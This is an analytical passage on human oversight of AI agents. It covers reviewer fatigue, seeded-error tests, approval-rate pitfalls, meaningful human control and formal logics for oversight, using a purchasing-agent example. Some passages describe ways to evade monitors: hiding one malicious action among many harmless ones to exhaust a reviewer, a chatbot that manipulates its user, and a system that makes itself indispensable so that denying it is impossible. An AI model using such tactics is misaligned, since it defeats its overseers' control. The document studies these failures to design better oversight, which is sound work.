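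In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82 and 46 percent, so experience reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

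In that study, nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong. Errors are usually rarer, which makes them harder to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) applies this to AI output: as a model makes fewer errors, its reviewers check less and miss a larger share of the errors that remain. If a purchasing agent began proposing half as many bad orders, fewer of them would get through unless its managers missed at least twice as large a share. But the managers would probably be checking less closely when a bad order did arrive.

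Fatigue is harder to quantify for AI oversight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates it by assuming that a reviewer catches fewer dangerous actions as reviews accumulate. In one version, the detection rate is 100 percent up to the 25th review, falls to 50 percent by the 50th, and is 20 percent from the 65th onwards. A guard program scores 125 actions by a coding agent for risk and sends the riskier ones to this reviewer. When it sends all 125, 57 percent of the dangerous actions get through, compared with 42 percent when it sends only the riskiest 64 percent.

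An attacker could exploit the same curve by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, if the guard escalates 88 percent of them, the tired reviewer lets the malicious one through 40 percent of the time. If the guard escalates 26 percent, the attack doesn't start to work until there are about 100 harmless actions. No people took part, and the results follow directly from the assumed curve, in which a fresh reviewer never errs and a tired one never recovers. They show what an escalation policy would have to handle if people tired in this way.

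Faas and colleagues studied eight university tutors who reviewed conversations. The tutors found the workload manageable but still called the task "tiring", "boring" and "like a chore", which doesn't fit a model in which only the number of cases matters. They were troubled by the repetition and by not knowing whether their comments changed anything. After two months the researchers revised the interface. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more stimulating, and a page for sharing odd cases gave the tutors a sense of community, but they remained uncertain about their impact.

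The study examined how the work felt, not how many errors the tutors caught, so it can't show that bored tutors reviewed badly. But it suggests that limiting the number of orders per manager may not be enough, because a manager who never learns what happened to a refused order has the same problem as the tutors.

### Less time for each decision

The best evidence on review time comes from the US patent office, where examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, according to Frakes and Wasserman. Each step up in pay reduces the hours allotted per application by 10 to 15 percent, until examiners at the top level have about half as long as those at the bottom. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through these promotions. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised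 applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were below average in quality.

The study follows the same examiners over time, so the promotion of more lenient examiners can't explain the result. A promotion does change other things besides the hours, such as the examiner's seniority. But the patents granted at the margin were of lower quality, as one would expect if examiners were running out of time.

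The law presumes that a patent application is valid, so an examiner who finds no reason to reject it in the time available grants it. At Cigna, according to the former employees, the quick outcome was a denial. In both cases, too little time favours the decision that takes less work. If a procurement manager can approve with one click but must explain a refusal in writing, short reviews will produce approvals.

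A shorter deadline can therefore improve compliance with the formula while making the decisions worse. The manager in the queueing example receives 24 orders an hour, reviews each in two minutes on average and decides 63 percent within ten minutes. Suppose the company cuts the deadline to five minutes, and the manager responds by cutting the average review to one minute. Suppose also that 5 percent of orders are bad, the manager never refuses a good one, and the share of bad orders caught falls from 80 to 50 percent.

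| | Ten-minute deadline | Five-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Average review | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Decided on time | 63% | 95% |
| Approved | 96% | 97.5% |
| Bad orders approved, per 1,000 orders | 10 | 25 |

The catch rates are invented, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their exact values. Halving the review time shortens the queue so much that the manager meets the stricter deadline far more often than they met the old one. A monitor records fewer violations, while more than twice as many bad orders get through.

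### What a high approval rate can mean

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of permission prompts. It is tempting to read this as proof of rubber-stamping, but perhaps 93 percent of the proposals deserved approval. An approval rate can't settle the question, because it combines the quality of the proposals with the quality of the review:

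`share refused = p × d + (1 − p) × f`

Here p is the share of proposals that are bad, d is the share of bad proposals that the reviewer refuses, and f is the share of good proposals that the reviewer refuses. A refusal rate of 7 percent could come from an agent with 7 percent bad proposals and a perfect reviewer, or from an agent with 20 percent bad proposals and a reviewer who refuses 35 percent of them and no good ones. A reviewer who refuses 7 percent of proposals at random produces the same rate whatever the agent does.

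Changes in how users oversee an agent over time are also ambiguous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run with automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have switched from checking each step to watching the work as a whole, although they may also have given the agent harder tasks.

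Naito points out that an institution sees only the errors its reviewers catch. If V is the number of outputs, it sees `V × p × d` errors and misses `V × p × (1 − d)`. When overloaded reviewers catch fewer errors, the recorded number falls. In the table above, refusals drop from 40 to 25 per 1,000 orders, and a company could easily mistake this for an improvement in its agent.

### Seeded errors

To separate p from d, the company needs some orders it already knows are bad. It can mix fictitious bad orders in with the real ones, such as an order whose bank details don't match the supplier's contract, and count how many of them the managers refuse. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If managers refuse 35 percent of the fictitious orders and 7 percent of the real ones, and rarely refuse good orders, about 20 percent of the real orders are probably bad.

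The seeded orders must look real to the manager, but the system must never place them, even if the manager approves:

`G(seed_i → G ¬execute_i)`

The company also has to keep them out of its figures on real orders, and they take up some of the managers' time.

A test like this measures whether managers catch the errors the company thought of. If every seeded order has the wrong bank details, managers may learn to check the bank details and nothing else. Subtler errors are hard to seed because people may not agree that they are errors. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, three language-model personas with different attitudes to risk labelled the same 125 actions. The cautious one labelled 45 safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers might agree more, but a company that seeds borderline orders will partly be measuring differences of opinion.

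Seeding also raises the catch rate it is meant to measure, because people find common targets more easily than rare ones. If a company makes one order in ten a fake, the measured rate will be higher than its managers' usual rate on real errors. Making one order in a hundred a fake reduces this effect but slows the test. At 24 orders an hour, managers would see about two fakes in an eight-hour day, so collecting 30 would take around three weeks. If they caught 24 of the 30, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 90 percent.

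### Review times and override rates

The time spent on each case is easy to record, and a very short time can rule out some kinds of review. A manager who approved an order five seconds after opening it didn't read its four pages of quotes in that time, but may have known the order already, as with a monthly delivery from the same supplier. A long time is even weaker evidence of how the order was reviewed, because it may have been open on the screen while the manager was at lunch.

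The pattern of review times across many orders is more informative than any single review time or the average. Managers who read what they approve should generally take longer over an order with a new supplier and a complicated contract than over a repeat order. If review times are the same for both kinds of order, or if 50 approvals arrive within ten seconds, the company has good reason to investigate, though it can't tell from the times how many of those approvals were wrong.

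The override rate is the share of the system's proposals that people reject or change. On its own it has the same weakness as the approval rate, so the company should check whether managers override the right proposals. Suppose an independent audit classifies 80 percent of past orders as low-risk and the rest as high-risk, and two managers each refuse 5 percent of all orders.

| | Low-risk orders refused | High-risk orders refused | All orders refused |
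|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | 1% | 21% | 5% |
| Manager B | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Manager A refuses more often when the risk is higher, while manager B's refusals could be random. But if the screen displays a risk score, manager A may be refusing anything with a high score. The comparison then measures the score more than the manager's judgement, so the audit has to use information that the managers didn't see.

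An audit should also cover approvals. The company can give a random sample of decided orders to a second reviewer who has enough time and doesn't see the first decision. Appeals are a poor substitute, as the Cigna case shows, because the people affected decide which cases get a second look. A purchasing agent's bad orders may produce no complaints, since an overpaid supplier has no reason to object.

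### A minimum review time

A company could write a minimum review time into the specification. The limit `F[30,600] decide` from earlier counts from the agent's action, so an order that has waited half a minute in the queue can receive an instant approval. The clock should start when the manager opens the order:

`G(open_i → G<60 ¬approve_i)`

The software can enforce this by keeping the approval button inactive for a minute. The rule covers only `approve`, because a manager who spots a fraud should be able to refuse at once. For a system like PxDx, where the concern is hasty denials, the minimum time should apply to `deny` instead.

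With this formula alone, a manager could open 50 orders together, wait one minute and approve them all. A second formula prevents a manager from opening another order j before finishing order i:

`G(open_i → ((¬open_j) W (decide_i ∨ timeout_i)))`

Together the two formulas make batch approval impossible and make the time needed for review explicit. With a minimum of one minute, 300,000 denials take at least 5,000 hours instead of 100, which is about two months of full-time work for 15 doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors. A company that adopts a minimum without adding staff will miss more deadlines. A manager who opens an order after 540 seconds can no longer approve it in time and has to refuse it or let it time out.

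Managers may not use the extra minute to review the order. The patent study suggests that people with more time examine more, but those examiners could spend their hours as they chose, and a locked button may only add to the tedium that the tutors described. The company can test this by applying the minimum to a random half of its orders and planting errors in both halves. If managers catch no more errors in the half with the minimum, they are spending the extra minute waiting.

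## Whether any formal property can capture meaningful human control

A manager can satisfy every timing formula discussed so far by waiting for the approval button to unlock and then clicking it without reading the order. Whether a better formula could exclude this manager depends on what "meaningful" control requires beyond a human acting in time. Philosophers, psychologists, lawmakers and military researchers have given different answers.

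### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes the purpose of such control as avoiding responsibility gaps, in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system does. The best-known account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018), sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Tracing requires every outcome to be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

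In a passage quoted in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven require "relevant understanding and endorsing by some human person", however well the system responds to reasons. A person's name in a log is therefore not enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

Neither condition mentions a deadline or a decision about each order. If the purchasing agent reliably follows the company's reasons, and the head of procurement understands and endorses how it works, it may meet both conditions while the managers are asleep. It can also fail the tracking condition even if a manager answers every alert. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a distinction between proximal reasons, which concern how a system carries out a strategy, and distal reasons, which concern why it has that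 strategy. A manager's wish to get an order out today is proximal, and the company's wish not to depend on a single supplier is distal. The agent could follow every decision the managers make for a year and still go against the distal reason by moving all the company's purchases to one supplier.

Researchers who measure these conditions have mostly studied driving, and their methods produce scores rather than yes-or-no answers. Calvert describes a model that rates how far each person involved with an automated car can exert meaningful control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines data on drivers' behaviour with questionnaires about how much control they felt they had.

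### Four conditions for an overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if the person meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | How a procurement manager could lack it |
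|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The purchasing software ignores the "deny" button |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation, including what would avert the risk | The screen leaves out the supplier's bank details |
| Self-control | The person can decide on any available action and carry it out | The work is so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it |
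| Fitting intentions | The person wants to do the job properly | A supplier has bribed the manager |

Causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. Sterz and colleagues therefore summarise their account as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". The bribed manager is responsible for the bad orders but is not an effective overseer, because the manager lacks fitting intentions.

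A workflow can weaken an overseer's intention to intervene even if nobody has bribed them. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must report each override may leave an output alone if they think they can't explain the override well. Time pressure can undermine several conditions at once, since a manager with three seconds to act may lack both the knowledge to decide and the time to press the button.

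### Article 14 and Article 22

Two European laws make human involvement a duty. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions about people, such as refusals of credit, that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

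Baum and Laux argue that Articles 22 and 14 require different things. Lawyers commonly read Article 22 as requiring a gate, meaning that no decision can be made without a human contribution. Article 14 instead requires a switch, in the form of someone outside the process who is prepared and able to correct it.

A human approval gate can exist without giving the person meaningful control, as a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA showed. A lender had a person in the process but relied heavily on the agency's score. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) explain the result by noting that the lender's employee only looked at the score, which software could easily have done.

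Article 14 mostly concerns abilities that the people in charge must be "enabled" to exercise, as appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Sterz and colleagues match these abilities to causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but find little equivalent for fitting intentions, because the law deals with people's actions rather than their motives.

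The article sets no general deadline, but one paragraph does translate easily into temporal logic. For certain biometric systems, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it:

`((¬act) W confirm_1) ∧ ((¬act) W confirm_2)`

This is an approval gate that requires two people to approve, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. It does not fit well with the view that Article 14 is only about switches.

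The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. An agent that buys office furniture may never fall under either article, because it makes no decisions about people. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives hiring, credit scoring and medicine as examples of high-risk uses. A company may still adopt the standard voluntarily.

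### Command before the action

According to a rival view, the ten-minute rule applies at the wrong time. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, considers weapons that act too fast for anyone to follow, and others, such as underwater surveillance vehicles, that do so little for so long that nobody could stay attentive. She proposes that people make the decision beforehand in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they want in case they later can't decide. Commanders would first work through the system's behaviour in simulations, slowed down for fast systems and sped up for slow ones.

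Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that "control" suggests micromanaging a machine with little autonomy. They prefer the military practice of mission command, in which a commander states the intent, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to proceed. They also report that the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that overseeing software agents consists mainly of specifying what an agent may do and inspecting what it did, rather than watching it live. According to Devitt, the International Committee of the Red Cross insists on human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation.

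Temporal logic suits the command view well because a specification is a command given in advance. Someone chose the 50,000 euros and the 600 seconds, and that choice affects every later order. A procurement team can spend weeks on such limits, whereas a manager has minutes for each order. But a director who signs the limits without understanding what they permit has rubber-stamped thousands of purchases at once. The limits also can't settle a case that nobody foresaw. Devitt offers her directive only as a method and doesn't say what limits it should contain. A well-tested directive is probably the better form of control for repetitive orders, but somebody still has to be able to step in for unusual ones.

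### Which party makes the choice

Since Article 14 and the condition of causal power both concern what a person is able to do, a formula about what happens can miss them. Suppose the company tests two approval screens. One has the buttons "approve" and "deny". The other has only "OK", and when the manager presses it, the software chooses whether to log `approve` or `deny`. Suppose also that managers always respond in time. Leaving out ticks, both systems produce the same two traces for an order:

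`propose, notify, approve, execute`

`propose, notify, deny`

Because the traces are the same, no LTL formula can be true of one screen and false of the other. Both screens satisfy the approval gate and the deadline. Computation tree logic, which can express that a denial is still possible, can't distinguish them either, because the two systems have the same states and transitions and differ only in who picks the transition. The "OK" button is an example of what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, which only seems to give the person influence. Logging the software's choices under separate names would reveal the difference, but only if the engineer has already noticed who is choosing.

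Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) adds an operator for this. The formula

`⟨⟨manager⟩⟩ G ¬execute`

means that the manager has a strategy that keeps the system from ever placing the order, whatever the software does. It is true with two buttons, since the manager can press "deny", and false with the "OK" button. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, give the example of an autonomous taxi that can drive in such a way that nobody ever dies. They also point out that checking a formula with one such operator amounts to synthesising a controller. The game is the one from reactive synthesis with the sides exchanged: the manager now has to win against every possible behaviour of the software.

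To require this ability for every order, the company can write

`⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ G(notify → ⟨⟨manager⟩⟩ G ¬execute)`

where the empty group ∅ means that the rest must hold on all traces. If the agent buys first, the ability needs a time limit. Arias, Jamroga and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic*, define a logic in which one can write

`⟨⟨manager⟩⟩ ∀F≤300 reversed`

This means that the manager can act so that, on every path that may follow, the system has reversed the order within 300 seconds.

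A crash in March 2018 shows how far such an ability can differ from a recorded response. An Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept misclassifying her, and it warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision. The trace therefore contains a warning and then a human takeover, but by the time of the warning the operator had no strategy that could have prevented the crash. An attentive operator might have braked earlier, and this one had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. All the criminal liability fell on the operator. This case would satisfy a tracing requirement that only requires a responsible person, although the company's technology had also failed.

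### Strategies a person can follow

A strategy to stop everything needs no information, because even a manager with a blank screen can deny every order. What the company wants is a manager who can stop the bad orders and let the good ones through:

`⟨⟨manager⟩⟩ F((bad ∧ denied) ∨ (good ∧ executed))`

Suppose two orders look identical on the manager's screen, but one has the wrong bank details. If a strategy may use every fact in the model, "deny the order with the wrong details" counts as a strategy and the formula is true, even though no manager could follow it. A realistic strategy must prescribe the same action wherever the manager sees the same thing, so it denies both orders or approves both. Either choice is wrong for one of them, so the formula is false. Mikulski and colleagues build this restriction into their definition by letting each agent's choices depend only on that agent's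 own state, which here would be what the manager can see.

The restriction makes checking harder. If several managers have to act together and each may use everything they have seen, no program can check such formulas in general. A program can check them for a single manager, but the time it needs may grow exponentially with the size of the model. Arias and colleagues prove that for strategies without memory, their timed logic is no harder to check than the same logic without strategies. A memoryless strategy describes fairly well managers who work in shifts and know only what is on the current screen, but it understates what a manager who remembers last month's dispute with the supplier can do.

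Even when a strategy depends only on what the manager sees, the manager may be unable to identify it. Suppose a purchase can be cancelled only through the supplier office where it was filed, either the German or the French one. There is time for one call, and the manager's screen doesn't show which office to call. The definition of Mikulski and colleagues considers only traces from the actual state, so the manager has the ability to cancel in either case because calling the right office would work, even though the manager can't tell which office that is.

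### What the manager can know

Epistemic logic adds an operator for knowledge. `K_m φ` means that the manager knows φ, and it is true at a point in a run if φ is true at every point that looks the same to the manager. In the example of the two offices, the manager knows that some call would work:

`K_m ⟨⟨manager⟩⟩ F reversed`

At each of two points that look alike to the overseer, some call would succeed, so a property that requires only that such a call exist is true at both. But this doesn't help the overseer choose a call. The specification must require a single strategy that works from every point that looks the same.

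The operator can also test whether a screen shows enough to justify an approval. Let `match_i` mean that the bank details on order i agree with the supplier's contract:

`G(approve_i → K_m match_i)`

If the screen shows both sets of details, the manager can tell whether an order matches, and approving a matching order satisfies the formula. If it shows only the supplier's name and the amount, there is always another point with the same screen but the wrong details, so every approval violates the formula, however careful the manager is.

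*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) uses MCMAS, a model checker that supports such operators, on teams of people and drones searching a disaster area. It checks requirements on safety, ethics and controllability, such as not acting against a human's authority. When a requirement fails, the checker returns a trace that shows the engineer how it failed. The largest model has 11 agents.

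This logic assumes an ideal knower. If four pages of quotes are open on the screen, the manager "knows" everything that follows from them, even after approving the order in five seconds. An engineer can make the model more realistic by counting a page as visible only once the manager has opened it, but the manager may open a page without reading it. A failed check is therefore much more informative than a passed one. If `K_m match_i` is false at an approval, the manager could not have known from the screen that the details were right, whereas if it is true, we learn only that the manager could have known.

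### Whether the decision depends on the order

A reviewer who approves everything satisfies `G(act → F≤600 decide)` on every trace. When an order is sound, this reviewer's trace may be identical to a careful colleague's. Baum and Laux make the related point that an overseer who watches and rightly does nothing has no effect on the output, but changes what would have happened to a defective one.

To detect that difference, one has to compare traces. A requirement on a whole set of traces, as opposed to each trace separately, is called a hyperproperty. A suitable one for the manager is:

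`for every trace π with an approved sound order, there is a trace π′ with the same order except for a visible defect, and a denial`

No LTL formula is equivalent to this requirement. Suppose a careful manager has two possible traces, one with a sound order and an approval and the other with a defective order and a denial. The requirement holds for the two traces together but fails for the approval trace alone. Any LTL formula that is true of both traces is also true of the approval trace alone, so it can't be equivalent to the requirement.

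A manager who decides by tossing a coin also passes, because any order might be denied. The company can exclude this manager by also requiring that any two traces with the same order have the same decision. That may be too strict for people, who don't always judge the same case the same way.

The comparison can establish different things depending on where the traces come from. A model normally allows the manager to approve or deny any order, so it contains the required denials even if the real managers never deny anything. Checking the model can therefore show only that the software follows the manager's decision. If two traces are the same until the manager approves in one and denies in the other, only the one with the approval may lead to a purchase. This check is useful, but it doesn't replace the strategy formula, because the "OK" screen would pass it.

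To learn whether a manager's decision depends on the order, the company needs traces of its actual managers. It can't show a manager the same order twice, once with a defect, because the manager would remember it. It can instead use the seeded errors described earlier, which supply the defective counterpart for a group of similar orders and give an estimated catch rate rather than a proof.

### Obedience and vigilance

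*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines control in terms of cause and effect. In its model, an AI system acts, a human may then request a shutdown (H = 0), and the system then either shuts down (S = 0) or doesn't. U is the value of the outcome for the human, with 0 as neutral. For the purchasing agent, "shutdown" can mean cancelling an order.

| Property | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
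| Obedience | `P(S=0 given do(H=0)) = 1` | If someone requests a shutdown, the system always shuts down |
| Vigilance | If the expected U of continuing is lower than that of shutting down, given what the human sees, then H = 0 | The human requests a shutdown whenever it is needed |
| Caution | Expected U with S = 0 is at least 0 | Shutting down does no harm on average |

The notation `do(H=0)` means that one sets H to 0 from outside and observes what follows, whether or not the human would ever have made the request. If a manager never denies anything, a formula such as `G(deny → G ¬execute)` holds vacuously on the manager's log, even if the "deny" button is broken. Carey and Everitt's definition still requires the button to work, which a tester can check by pressing it.

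An agent's obedience alone doesn't protect the company. Suppose a good order gains the company 1 unit, a bad one loses it 50, and a cancelled one makes no difference. If 5 percent of orders are bad and the manager approves them all, the company loses an average of 1.55 units per order even with a perfectly obedient agent (`0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55`). If the manager sees which orders are bad and denies them, the company gains an average of 0.95 units per order with the same agent.

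Carey and Everitt prove that a system is beneficial on average if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. A vigilant human requests a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, and an obedient system complies. The outcome is therefore at least as good as if the system always shut down, and a cautious system ensures that shutting down is harmless. Without caution, a system could make itself indispensable. For example, a system that orders warehouse stock might let supplies run so low that denying its next order would stop production, and even a vigilant manager would then approve a poor order.

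Vigilance depends on what the human sees. If the manager can't tell good orders from bad and 5 percent are bad, the average order loses money, so a vigilant manager has to deny them all. If only 1 percent are bad, the average order gains `0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49` units, so a manager with a blank screen who approves everything counts as vigilant. The definition therefore guarantees a good result on average without guaranteeing that anybody has reviewed an order.

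A system has a further property, non-obstruction, if the result would still be at least as good as a shutdown under each change to the human's wishes being considered. Carey and Everitt illustrate the difference with a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the manipulated user requests. The chatbot shuts down exactly when it should, but it fails completely if the user's wish changes to simply being obeyed. They prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive under all changes that leave the human's vigilance intact. A purchasing agent that ignored the managers and always made the right decision would likewise be useful to the company without being under its control.

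These definitions are precise but hard to apply. Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true values, which no engineer can write down in full. If an engineer could, the system could pursue those values directly, and the human's instructions would be largely unnecessary. Obedience doesn't have this problem, although someone still has to define what counts as a shutdown when the agent has handed part of its work to other agents. All the properties describe a particular human and system together, so testing a system with one manager doesn't show that the properties hold with another.

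### How much the human contributes

Chiodo and colleagues classify human involvement using oracle machines, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. In their version the source is a person, who may also stop the program at any point. A question is a "real query" if different answers can lead to different outputs, not counting the case in which the person stops the program and there is no output.

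| Type | Human contribution | In procurement |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | No real query, so the person can only let the program finish or stop it | The manager approves or blocks a finished order |
| Endpoint action | One real query, whose answer is the output | The manager chooses one of three quotes |
| Involved interaction | More than one real query, possibly without a fixed limit | The agent asks what the part is for, revises the order and asks again |

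In computability theory, endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction and involved interaction to a Turing reduction. By this classification, a plain approval gate is only trivial monitoring, although Baum and Laux would consider the manager at that gate to be in the loop. Besanson's SARC also lets the manager change an order and prompts the model for a new plan after a denial, so the manager's answers can lead to different purchases.

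Chiodo and colleagues argue that the law should require at least endpoint action and ideally involved interaction, because a person who contributes earlier can bring in more knowledge and notice more problems. But they add that the more often human and machine influence each other, as they do in involved interaction, the harder it is to trace a failure to whoever caused it.

The classification measures how much the person's answers could matter, which isn't the same as control. It gives no weight to a veto, which is often the most important power a person can have, particularly over a weapon. A system can also ask many questions that add nothing. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of asking the human "What is 1+1?", which software could answer. They concede that it is easy to show that a human is in the loop, but much harder to show how much the human will have to do.

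### A necessary check or an empty one

Defenders of formal properties can argue that some of them are necessary for meaningful human control. If the manager has no strategy for stopping an order, paying close attention will not help, and a model checker can detect this before the company buys anything. Formulas are also easier to audit than general principles. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete, testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could afterwards justify whatever it did as the best available option. Fixing a formula in advance makes both much harder.

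Critics reply that companies will satisfy the formula and neglect its purpose. Langer and colleagues see this danger in checklists, which can confirm that a system has a stop button and a trained overseer, but not that the oversight works. A formula is in effect a very precise item on such a list. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that evaluations should measure whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long they take and how well the system recovers, not just whether there is an approval prompt. It adds that a user who approves a general plan can't catch an error in the details, and that asking the user after an irreversible action notifies them but gives them no control.

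The defenders' argument doesn't work for bounded response. When a manager responds late at an approval gate, the deadline formula fails even though the gate has worked. A commander who has set good limits in advance may not decide on individual actions. The deadline formula is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control, though a company may want it for other reasons, such as prompt service.

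The strategy formula, restricted to what the person can see, is a much better candidate for a necessary condition. It expresses most of what Sterz and colleagues mean by causal power. It can also cover command, since a commander's strategy may be to choose limits before the system starts. The critics' objection still applies if the company treats this formula as proof of effective oversight.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments in which overseers face real errors, and using the experiments when a checklist gives unclear results. But a manager who rubber-stamps decisions and has a working "deny" button clearly passes the checklist, so no experiment would follow. It would be safer to decide when to run experiments based on how much harm a missed error could do, even though experiments are expensive and their results may not transfer to another workplace.

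### The conditions that resist formalization

The standards differ in how much of them a formula can express.

| Standard | What a formula can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person has a strategy that works in time and uses only what the person sees | Whether the model matches the real system |
| Epistemic access | The screen shows enough to answer a given question | Whether the person reads and understands it |
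| Self-control | Limits on workload and working hours | Whether the person is paying attention |
| Fitting intentions | Almost nothing | Why the person decides as they do |
| Tracking | Decisions depend on reasons that someone has listed | Which reasons are relevant |
| Tracing | A named person authorised each action | Whether that person understood and endorsed it |

Attention and understanding are hard to formalise because they happen in a person's mind, and the events in a log are at best signs of them. A company can record more signs, such as eye movements or answers to a short question about the order, and each makes thoughtless approval a little harder. But managers can learn to produce these signs without paying attention or understanding the order.

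Intentions are even harder to capture. Two managers might make the same decision on every order in the model, one to protect the company and the other because he takes bribes from a supplier whose offers currently happen to be the best. They produce the same traces and have the same strategies available, so neither can be used to tell them apart. Their decisions would differ only if the supplier's offers got worse. An engineer can add that possibility to the model, but would have to anticipate every such temptation.

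The difficulty with tracking lies in the standard itself. *Meaningful human control* (2021) describes it as responsiveness to the moral reasons "relevant in the circumstances", and no list of reasons covers all circumstances. Sterz and colleagues similarly require overseers to have "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions. They left these terms vague on purpose, because a factory robot and a university admissions system call for different kinds of oversight. For a particular system, someone can replace "sufficient" with a list of facts that the screen must show, and a program can then check that the screen shows them, but whether the list is long enough remains a matter of judgement.

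This limits a formula's use in court. European standards bodies are writing technical standards for the AI Act, and a company that follows them will be presumed to comply with it. But Sterz and colleagues point out that in a dispute, courts will still have to examine whether the oversight was effective in that case.
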